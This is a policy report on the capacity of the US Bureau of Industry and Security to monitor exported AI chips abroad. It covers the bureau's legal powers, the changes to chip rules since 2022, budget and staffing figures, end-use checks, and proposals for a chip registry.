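# Strengthening the US Bureau of Industry and Security's capacity to monitor AI chips in foreign data centres

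## What the bureau does and which AI chips it controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of servers containing them, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The US government's main worry is that China could use the chips for military and intelligence work. BIS decides who abroad may have them and on what terms. It is also meant to make sure those terms are kept after export, when the chips are in another country and belong to a company that may never have dealt with the US government. This monitoring is intended to catch diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export did not permit.

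### The bureau's parts and powers

According to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, BIS's Export Administration writes the regulations and handles licence applications. It shares the applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which each make their own recommendation, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements.

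Export Enforcement employs the special agents and analysts who investigate suspected violations. It also runs end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that a foreign party is genuine and that an exported item is where it should be and serves a permitted use. Pre-licence checks take place before BIS grants a licence, and post-shipment verifications take place after delivery. After an unfavourable check or investigation, a foreign company may be placed on the Unverified List, which is for parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm, or on the much harsher Entity List. Exports to parties on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

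BIS added a third unit, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, in fiscal year 2022 to protect US supply chains from technology that foreign adversaries make or control. In January 2025, for instance, BIS banned certain sales and imports of connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian hardware or software. This work does not involve checking chips abroad. The office matters here mostly for understanding BIS budgets, because it took more than half of the positions that GAO counted as BIS growth between 2013 and 2024.

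BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act empowers the President to control exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, which applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section allows officials to demand books and records from anyone subject to the Act, issue subpoenas, search and seize items being exported unlawfully, make arrests, and carry out post-shipment verifications. If a person ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order compliance and punish refusal as contempt.

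The same section requires BIS to keep licence applications and enforcement files from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release serves the national interest. BIS must give them to Congress if the chairman or ranking minority member of a responsible committee asks. GAO also has access, but everyone else has to judge the programme from what BIS chooses to publish.

### How a chip comes under control

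The EAR use the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a code. A chip's performance determines whether it falls under entry 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips. Computers containing those chips fall under 4A090. BIS can also act more quickly, because the U.S. Code lets it notify a particular company that it needs a licence without first amending the regulations for everyone.

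Whether a shipment of a listed chip needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The EAR sort destinations into country groups, and China, including Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is. A shipment to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, when some exporters seem to have thought it had lapsed.

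Three terms describe the ways a chip can change hands or places:

- An **export** is a shipment from the United States to another country.
- A **re-export** is a shipment from one foreign country to another, for example from Malaysia to China.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The chip need not move at all.

All three can require a US licence because the controls attach to the item and still apply after the first buyer takes delivery. Otherwise, anyone could evade them with a single resale. A company that buys used servers from another company in Jakarta may therefore need to apply to BIS for a licence, even if neither has ever traded with an American.

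US rules also cover many foreign-made items. This matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. The main instrument is the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, it subjects a foreign-made item to the EAR if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major components are such products. A separate *de minimis* rule covers foreign-made goods that contain US content, and exempts those in which the controlled US share is small enough.

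Two penalties in 2026 show how far US export controls reach, though neither involved AI chips. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and software made in plants that relied on equipment derived from US technology. The products were German but still needed US licences, and Bosch paid BIS a penalty of about $36 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The US firm Applied Materials shipped chipmaking machines to its Korean affiliate for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff had reasoned that assembly in Korea made the machines Korean, but that test comes from import law and is not in the EAR. The penalty was about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum, according to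 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

### The rules since October 2022

BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them in the following years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding progressively, "albeit in fits and starts".

The largest change came in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, extended licence requirements from China and other countries of concern to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were largely exempt, arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and most other countries were in a middle tier with quotas. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris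 Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), BIS would presume to approve licences for a middle-tier country until its chips reached a fixed allocation, and would refuse them after that. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. The rule also introduced controls on the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. Enforcing the quotas and percentage caps would have required BIS to know how many chips were in each country, which would have made monitoring considerably more demanding.

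The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. The Biden administration presented it as a way to keep the most advanced AI training in the United States and closely allied countries while letting the technology spread elsewhere under safeguards. Industry and several partner governments objected, and the Trump administration called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

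The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed legally in force for another eighteen months. In May 2026, GAO agreed with the department that the planned rescission was still unfinished (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). But it disagreed about the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

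Lawyers disagreed about the practical consequences. Holland & Knight (2026) expected little to change, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. Pillsbury (2026) was more cautious, noting that the government has five years to bring a case, so companies that had shipped in reliance on a press release carried some risk. That risk looks small for a company that did what BIS had publicly said it could do, but having a legally binding rule that BIS did not enforce was awkward.

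BIS ended that situation on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Two pieces of the old rule survive, as Morrison Foerster notes: a licence exception for companies in the chip manufacturing supply chain, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. (The new document says "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones said "AI", because a presidential order told agencies to change the term.)

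As of December 2026, exporters generally need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries in the EAR's groups of concern, unless a specific exemption applies. BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files reports. The rules have loosened for the United Arab Emirates, whose government and certain approved companies have been able to receive chips without a licence since July. The headquarters test applies everywhere. In January, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for exports of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule is interim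 and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

### What monitoring has to find out

With the quotas gone, BIS does not need a running total for each country to apply the law. But the remaining rules depend on facts that can change after delivery. For any group of chips abroad, monitoring has to establish whether the chips are still at the declared site, who owns and runs the site, and who uses the computing power.

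An official who confuses a chip's location, ownership and use will miss things. A visitor with a list of serial numbers can often confirm where a chip is. Ownership has to be traced through company registers and shareholdings, sometimes several layers deep, and an inspector can learn little about it by looking at servers. Use is harder still to see from the outside, because a customer can rent a chip's computing power over a network from the other side of the world. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, held that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position by requiring a licence, with some exceptions, when a foreign data centre supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with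 headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

AI chips can be exported lawfully and later used in violation of the rules without being moved. Suppose that a Spanish data centre company with Spanish owners receives 500 advanced AI servers on 1 March 2027. The shipment is lawful because the EAR require no licence for Spain and the exporter has looked into the buyer and knows of no forbidden use. On 1 April the company rents most of the servers over the internet to a developer in Shenzhen that wants to train a language model, without first getting the licence it needs to do so. An inspector who compared the serial numbers with the delivery papers on 2 April would find every server in its place.

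The serial numbers would still match if the company had sold the servers, without moving them, to the Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese group. That sale would be an in-country transfer and would be unlawful without a licence under the headquarters test.

### Where the bureau's authority stops

If the Spanish manager in the example refuses to show the customer contracts, the inspector can do nothing on the spot, because BIS has no police authority abroad. Its agents may carry firearms and execute warrants in the United States, but the U.S. Code allows them to investigate abroad only so far as is "consistent with applicable law", and Spanish law decides who may enter a building in Spain. Congress can authorise a BIS official to make a post-shipment verification, but it cannot oblige a foreign company to let the official in. The older export control statute, in the U.S. Code (2015), likewise let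 American customs officers search and seize goods abroad only where an arrangement with another country authorised them to do enforcement work.

An export control officer, the BIS official at an embassy or consulate who carries out most end-use checks, can visit a data centre only with permission. BIS has to apply pressure from the United States. It can refuse the next licence, put the company on one of its lists, or pursue a penalty, which matters most to a business with American assets, customers or suppliers. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing under the EAR.

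## Export enforcement money and staff, 2013 to 2025

In mid-2025 BIS had twelve officers overseas and about 150 criminal investigators at home, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. These staff handled AI chips along with firearms, aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else the EAR cover. The number of foreign data centres BIS could visit therefore depended on how much Congress spent on Export Enforcement and how fast the unit's other work was growing.

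GAO's June 2025 review, which covers fiscal years 2013 to 2024, is the most careful account of that growth. (Fiscal 2024 ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024.) The table gives GAO's figures, except for the 2024 count of end-use checks, which comes from BIS's 2026 budget request.

| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | about $94 million | $191 million | +104% |
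| Appropriation in 2024 dollars | about $125 million | $191 million | +52% |
| Funded positions, whole bureau | 403 | 585 | +45% |
| Funded positions, Export Administration | 217 | 218 | +0.5% |
| Funded positions, Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Funded positions, supply chain office | 0 | 104 | new |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | over 1,440 | about +39% |

BIS gained 182 positions, but 104 went to the supply chain office (the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services). Export Enforcement gained 76. Export Administration gained one, although it processed 53 per cent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013. At the end of fiscal 2024, 19 of Export Enforcement's 247 funded positions were vacant.

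### Did the budget stand still for a decade?

People who want more money for BIS often say that its budget has hardly changed for years. *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Export Compliance Manager, went further and said the budget "hasn't been increased in nearly a decade".

BIS's annual funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Congress gave it about $133 million for 2021, $141 million for 2022 plus $22 million because of the war in Ukraine, and $191 million for 2023. GAO puts the rise from 2013 to 2024 at 104 per cent, but its starting year slightly exaggerates the trend because Congress took back $8.2 million of the 2013 appropriation. Without that cut, the rise would have been just under 90 per cent.

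*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, makes a more careful version of the claim. Citing a letter from BIS, it says the budget for "core export control functions" had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. That budget excludes the supply chain office, and the comparison starts three years before GAO's figures do. The executive summary omits both "core" and the adjustment for inflation, and calls funding "mostly stagnant".

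GAO's figures allow a rough test of the careful version. BIS told GAO that it had used $26 million of its 2023 increase for the supply chain office. Subtracting that from the 2024 appropriation leaves $165 million for everything else, which, after inflation, is about 30 per cent more than BIS had in 2013. The increase since 2010 could well be smaller, because 2013 was a low year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* states that resources for its national security programmes had risen by more than 50 per cent since 2012. Prices rose by about a third over roughly the same period, so a 50 per cent rise would mean real growth of a little over a tenth. "Slow growth" seems a fair description of the core budget, and "flat" is a slight exaggeration.

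Congress appropriated $191 million for the bureau in each of fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the years that matter most for AI chips. The chip controls came in October 2022, in the first days of fiscal 2023. For 2025 the Biden administration had asked for $223.4 million and 611 positions. The request included $8 million and six positions to keep export control officers in Finland and Taiwan and to add others in Central and South America.

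### The Ukraine money of 2022

The $22 million for Ukraine is the nearest precedent for a sudden, temporary increase in export enforcement. Congress approved it in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, and BIS had until the end of September 2024 to spend it. BIS could not use the money to add permanent positions, but Congress let it hire temporary staff without the usual competitive procedure.

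BIS created 57 temporary posts. During 2023 and 2024 it moved 56 of the people in them into permanent jobs, 26 in Export Enforcement and 30 in Export Administration, and began paying them from its regular budget. These jobs already existed and were vacant, so the moves did not add to the number of permanent positions at BIS.

The conversion went smoothly because BIS had enough vacancies and Congress had raised its regular appropriation by $50 million for 2023, well before the temporary money ran out. Those conditions might not recur. A similar temporary sum for checking AI chips could bring in staff quickly, but BIS would need to find permanent salaries for them within two or three years or let them go just as they had learned the job.

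Emergency money also tends to be restricted to a narrow purpose. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the Ukraine money paid for extra checks in countries where goods were being diverted to Russia, and BIS could not spend it on the growing problem of diversion to China.

### More checks and more cases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. The number fell to a little over 1,440 in 2024. In 2025 it rose to 1,840, in 73 countries, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of these were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications.

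Export control officers made about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. If all twelve overseas officers were at their posts for the whole year, each averaged about 135 checks, or nearly three a week, on top of other duties such as working with local governments. An officer who keeps up that pace has little time to inspect a site with thousands of servers.

The annual report divides the 1,840 checks by timing, not by product, so it doesn't show how many concerned AI chips. GAO's counts for earlier years also combine every kind of item. A congressional committee could ask BIS for the number, which would be among the most useful figures because the total is a poor guide to how many checks involve chips. Across fiscal 2022 and 2023, for instance, BIS made 1,304 checks because of concerns about diversion to Russia. That must have been a large share of its work, given that it made 1,509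 checks of all kinds in 2023.

Investigators in the United States also had heavy caseloads. The 2026 request puts the average at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, although a later page gives 23 cases per field agent. According to the request, agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who work on similar export cases usually have 6 to 10, and the bureau's caseload left its agents unable to pursue many potential violations.

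These figures come from a request to Congress for more agents, and agencies may define a "case" differently, but the gap is wide enough that differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of it. The variety of the work also makes the load harder to manage. BIS investigations that led to convictions in 2025 involved firearms smuggled to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a jig grinder (a precision machine tool) for Russia.

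A heavy caseload at home affects monitoring abroad because the same investigators have to follow up when a check finds something wrong and travel to make checks in countries that no export control officer covers.

### How small budgets limited the checks

In mid-2024 BIS had eleven export control officers in nine countries, plus an analyst in Canada. Each officer covered the host country and a surrounding area, but some countries fell outside these areas. In those countries, which Senate staff examined closely, BIS relied on Sentinel teams, pairs of agents who visited a country and usually made 25 to 30 checks in a week.

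The Sentinel programme had no budget line of its own. BIS paid for each trip with money meant for other things, so it generally visited countries outside the officers' areas only every two or three years. If a company in one of those countries sold its servers to a forbidden buyer a month after a visit, the servers could be gone for two years before anyone came back to check.

Journalists and researchers had identified companies in Armenia and Georgia that helped Russia obtain American chips, mostly ordinary semiconductors of the kind found in Russian weapons, not advanced AI chips. Exports to Armenia by four large US chipmakers were nearly twelve times as high in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. BIS officials told Senate staff that they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

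BIS may also have had too few Mandarin speakers. The Senate report cites an earlier House Foreign Affairs Committee review in which a former BIS official recalled that the bureau had only one employee proficient in the language. This is one former official's recollection of one period, but such a shortage would hinder enforcement. Companies in China and Hong Kong keep many of their records in Chinese, and investigators who cannot read them are at a serious disadvantage.

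Old computer systems wasted some of the time that BIS did have. Its core systems dated from 2006. When the Senate staff tried out the licensing database in August 2024, they found that:

- Users could search for only one company at a time.
- Some fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated".
- Analysts sometimes ran overlapping searches, exported the results to Excel and combined the spreadsheets by hand.

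The separate system for investigations could not search the text in its documents. Earlier interviews by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS staff spent about 80 per cent of their time looking for data and 20 per cent analysing it. These figures were the staff's own estimate, and nobody seems to have measured the time spent. BIS officials thought that new systems would cost $100 million, either at once or over four years. This is more than the $86 million that all of Export Enforcement received in 2024.

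Much of the Senate staff's evidence about money comes from BIS letters and briefings, which may overstate the shortage because agencies rarely tell Congress that they have enough. But the small numbers of checks in particular countries and the lack of a budget line for Sentinel trips are matters of record.

The staff also thought BIS could have done more with the money it had. Between the start of fiscal 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the export compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies, and it let companies decide what those programmes should contain. Stricter requirements would have shifted some of the work to exporters, but BIS would still have needed people to read what they submitted.

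BIS made over a quarter more checks in 2025 than in 2024 with almost exactly the same budget, which is further evidence that funding only loosely determines the number of checks. The annual report does not explain the increase. Officers may have worked more efficiently or chosen sites that were quicker to visit. The total does not show which, so anyone comparing years would also need to know how long the checks took and what the officers examined.

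### The $20 million withheld in March 2025

BIS's $191 million appropriation for 2025 shrank in March of that year because Congress had designated part of it as emergency funding. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 had capped much of federal spending for 2024 and 2025 but exempted emergency funding. Congress designated $20 million of BIS's 2024 appropriation as emergency funding, and the law that funded the government for the rest of 2025 kept this arrangement.

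Under section 1110 of that law, certain emergency money becomes available only if the President also designates it as an emergency requirement. On 24 March 2025 President Trump did so for 16 appropriations but not for another 11, according to a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025). BIS's $20 million was among the 11. He acted on *Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement*, a memorandum from Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the White House.

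Government Executive (2025) reported that the decision affected about $3 billion across the government. The administration's reason was that Congress had "improperly designated" the money as emergency funds. This has some merit as a criticism of budgeting, since the $20 million was part of what BIS received year after year. The legal question was whether the President could choose among the items.

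Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, argued that he could not, because the administration had to follow the law as written, whatever anyone thought of the 2023 deal. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said that the President had to accept all the emergency money or none of it, and that Vought had applied the same provision that way during Trump's first term. Her letter and the senators' are in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

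Six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) called the administration's decision to cut BIS's funding illegal and asked how the cut would affect the bureau. They put the loss at 10.5 per cent of its budget. The cut left BIS with $171 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut* (2025).

Sources use different figures for BIS's 2025 budget. Some give $191 million, the amount Congress appropriated, and others give $171 million, the amount left after the President withheld his designation. When a House committee proposed $303 million for 2026, Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) calculated the increase as 59 per cent from the higher figure and 77 per cent from the lower one.

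Budget tables from the White House (2026) show that BIS received another $19 million in 2025 by transfer from a different Commerce Department account, which brought it back to $190 million. The Department of Commerce's *FY2026 Presidents Budget Request Control Table* (2025) already listed $190.1 million at the end of May 2025, so the department had probably arranged the transfer by then. Congress enacted $191 million, BIS had $190 million available after the transfer, and the $171 million figure is accurate only for the period before it.

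Export Enforcement committed about $91 million in 2025, the same as in 2024, so the episode did not reduce its full-year spending. It may still have delayed hiring, because a manager who has just lost a tenth of the budget is unlikely to fill vacancies.

BIS as a whole shrank in 2025. The White House tables record the equivalent of 497 full-time employees that year, against 556 in BIS's own figures for 2024, though the two may not be strictly comparable. Export Compliance Manager reported that most of BIS's senior leaders had left in the administration's first two months, through early retirements it described as forced. That spring, the administration asked Congress for the largest funding increase in BIS's history.

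### No plan for how many people it needs

A larger budget would be easier to judge if BIS could show how many people its work requires. It last tried to calculate this for the whole bureau in 2016, by looking at which tasks its staff did, how often they did them and how long each one took. The resulting plan recommended investments for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO read BIS's budget requests for those years and found no mention of the plan. BIS officials could not say what had happened to it, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

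Since then BIS has decided its staffing needs one year at a time. Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets, and a recent focus on extra sources of money such as the Ukraine supplement, discouraged them from planning further ahead. They also said they often cut their requests heavily to fit legal spending limits. In March 2024 the Commerce Department produced what it called a workload assessment, which found that BIS needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. GAO asked for the analysis behind it, but the material it received did not include the model that produced the numbers.

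BIS counts its checks and licence applications, but not the time each one takes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that BIS wanted to inspect 200 foreign data centres a year, and that each inspection took one officer six working days, including preparation, travel and the written report. The inspections would take 1,200 working days, or six officers who each had 200 days a year to spend on them. If each inspection took 15 days, BIS would need 15 officers. The same calculation would give a real estimate once someone had recorded how long inspections take.

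GAO recommended that BIS develop a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. But in December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to the report's recommendations, and GAO still lists this one as open.

Congress raised Export Enforcement to 299 positions for 2026. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, testified that its enforcement resources were still "spread too thin". He said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which, taken literally, means tens of thousands of people. The budget he was defending asked for 669 positions. Without a workload analysis, Congress has little basis for deciding whether that is too many or too few.

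## Keeping a record of where exported chips are

An inspector who enters a data centre without a list can count the servers but cannot tell whether any are missing. BIS therefore needs an inventory of which AI chips went abroad, who bought them and where each one should be now, but it does not appear to have one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that BIS, chip designers and exporters all lack a clear picture of how much smuggling there is, where it happens and who is behind it. BIS has only partial records, most of which others created for other purposes.

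### Export filings and licences

When controlled goods leave the United States, the exporter normally files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System (AES). The declaration lists the exporter, the foreign recipient, the destination country, the item's control-list code, quantity and value, and either a licence number or the exporter's grounds for shipping without one. BIS can use these filings to estimate how many AI servers a company has received from the United States, but it cannot identify a particular server because exporters do not have to list serial numbers.

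AES also covers only goods that leave from the United States. A server built in Taiwan and flown straight to Frankfurt needs no AES filing, even though the EAR apply to it. This gap is probably large, because so much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan.

Licence applications contain more detail, including the intended user and use, but they describe planned sales, and exporters submit them only when they need a licence. In June 2025 CNAS expected BIS to receive very few applications for advanced AI chips, because BIS was refusing them for whole countries. BIS will probably receive more now that it considers some sales to China and requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

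A licence can carry conditions, such as a limit on who may use the chips. An auditor needs to know which conditions were in the final licence, and even other agencies have sometimes been mistaken about this. Defense Department officials told GAO of seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said that the conditions on three of those repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that the conditions on the other two did not fit the transaction. The officials found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new ones.

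### Reports that BIS requires

BIS can also make companies report sales that need no individual licence. In 2023 it set up a notification procedure for certain advanced chips. Each notification had to describe the chip's performance and name exactly one recipient and one end user. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that no distributor could be a party. This produces a clear record, but it does not suit a market where distributors handle many sales.

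The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required advance notice of some large shipments. According to JD Supra, the threshold was 3.2 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that BIS uses in its chip rules. About 200 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that threshold.

Another set of reports comes from the factories. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* tightened the rules for foundries, which make chips, and for the companies that package them. BIS presumes that the advanced logic chips these companies export are controlled data centre chips unless the companies can show otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports relating to chip designers that BIS has authorised but not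 yet fully approved. These reports can cover chips that never enter the United States, but they concern a stage before the chips are built into servers.

Since November 2026, exporters have also had to report licence-free shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five high-risk countries.

### Manufacturers' records

The companies that make and sell chips have the best information about individual chips. According to *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing hardware, most makers of AI chips already give them serial numbers. A sales record can link a serial number to the first buyer. Warranty and repair records can be more useful, because a customer who wants a replacement has to identify the faulty part and say where to send the new one. If someone in Shenzhen requests a repair for a server that was sold to a company in Jakarta, BIS has a lead to investigate.

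Nvidia's records would cover most of the market, since CNAS puts the company's share of AI chip sales at 80 to 95 per cent. BIS can demand these records under its existing powers, and the EAR require companies to keep export records for five years.

Nvidia usually sells to server builders, which may sell through several layers of distributors. On large orders Nvidia often negotiates with both the builder and the buyer, so it may know the intended user. On smaller orders it may know only the builder. CNAS argues that the law also gives companies a reason not to look further, because penalties depend partly on whether they acted wilfully or negligently. An industry association cited by CNAS said that some chip companies audit their distributors' sales data or forbid customers to resell, but did not say which companies do what.

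### One server from factory to data centre

The path of an invented but ordinary server shows where these records stop:

1. **Chip maker.** A foundry in Taiwan makes eight chips for an American designer, and another company packages them. The designer records eight serial numbers and sells the chips to a server builder in Taiwan.
2. **Server builder.** The builder installs the chips in one server and gives it a serial number of its own. Only the builder may know which chips are in which server. Without that link, BIS could have a list of chips and a list of servers and be unable to match them.
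3. **Reseller.** The builder ships the server to a reseller in Ireland. The shipment does not leave from the United States, so there is no AES filing, and Ireland requires no licence. The builder's invoice is the main evidence of the sale.
4. **Data centre.** The reseller sells the server to a data centre company in Portugal. This is the first resale, and the trail often breaks here. The designer may not learn the new owner's name unless the owner asks for technical support.
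5. **Second owner.** Three years later the Portuguese company sells the server to a broker. The warranty has expired, and nobody in the original chain has any commercial reason to ask where it went.

Repairs can also make the record inaccurate without any wrongdoing. If the Portuguese company replaces a faulty chip in the second year, the server keeps its serial number but contains a chip that is not on the builder's list. An inspector could mistake the replacement for tampering.

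Smugglers can also supply a complete set of papers. CNAS describes a case, reported by the technology news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the company set up a local shell company with a website and an email address. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff inspected them, before shipping them to China. Every sales record would have shown a Malaysian buyer and a real Malaysian address.

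### The January 2026 rule on H200 chips for China

BIS's rule on the Nvidia H200 and similar chips requires far more information from exporters than an ordinary filing does. It applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed, including AMD's MI325X. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must make a series of certifications. The table groups most of them by subject, and its right-hand columns give an assessment of how BIS could test them.

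| The exporter certifies that | BIS could check | Harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The chip has the stated performance, and a stated number have gone to US customers | Lab results and the maker's sales accounts | Little |
| Exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Order books and delivery dates | What the factory would otherwise have made |
| Exports to China and Macau will stay within half of US sales of the same chip, measured in TPP | AES filings and licences, added up across exporters | Sales by one exporter that another cannot see |
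| The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and no barred party will have remote access | Names, against BIS's lists | Front companies and actual use |
| The buyer screens its customers and secures its site | The written procedures, and the site if the buyer allows a visit | Whether staff follow the procedures |

The exporter also has to list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. It usually has to get these names from the buyer, so any the buyer leaves out will also be missing from the application.

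An independent US laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, but it may choose a sample from each batch rather than test every chip. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Its tests should catch an exporter who describes a more powerful chip as an H200, but they don't show where the chips go afterwards.

The rule incidentally helps record-keeping. Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries. Lawful H200 shipments under this policy must therefore pass through the United States, where they produce an AES filing.

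Bureau of Industry and Security officials promised in the rule to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method they think appropriate. They expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Someone could read that many closely, but checking the claims in them would take much longer. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* makes the general point that more licensed trade will require more resources to monitor licence conditions.

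The rule requires neither serial numbers nor a report after delivery, which is its largest omission. BIS could add both as conditions of individual licences. Otherwise, it may have no list of the chips that the buyer received, despite having a long description of the buyer's security.

### Proposals for a chip registry

A chip registry would combine these scattered records into a database that lists each chip's owner and location. The proposals differ on who would keep the registry and which events would have to be reported.

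CNAS proposes that BIS keep the database and that companies report transfers. Anyone who started a transaction that changed the owner or location of more than 100 controlled servers or similar items would have to send BIS a standard form within a month if the transaction involved a foreign party or place. CNAS thinks BIS could do this with its existing budget and legal powers.

The threshold of 100 limits the paperwork but leaves an obvious loophole. A buyer could order 99 servers with eight chips each, or 792 chips in total, and nobody would have to report the sale. CNAS itself notes that smugglers can combine small orders into large clusters in China. BIS could reduce the problem by adding up each buyer's purchases over a year, but small sellers would then have to report more often.

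Members of Congress have proposed two other approaches. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported AI chip product's location and current user. The department could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the products to supply this information. The record would not cover chips in the United States.

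The Chip Security Act, a bill mainly about location verification, takes a narrower approach. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, would require a company with an export licence to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the approved place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. These reports would give BIS leads but not an inventory of chips, because companies would have to report only when they obtained such information. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and LegiPlex's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates the committee's report to 26 March 2026.

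A separate organisation could keep the register instead, as in *OHGOOD*. Companies might trust it more with their sales data, but it would lack BIS's power to demand records and punish false statements. *OHGOOD* also argues for starting soon and defining the covered chips broadly, because removing a chip from a register is much easier than tracing one that has already been sold.

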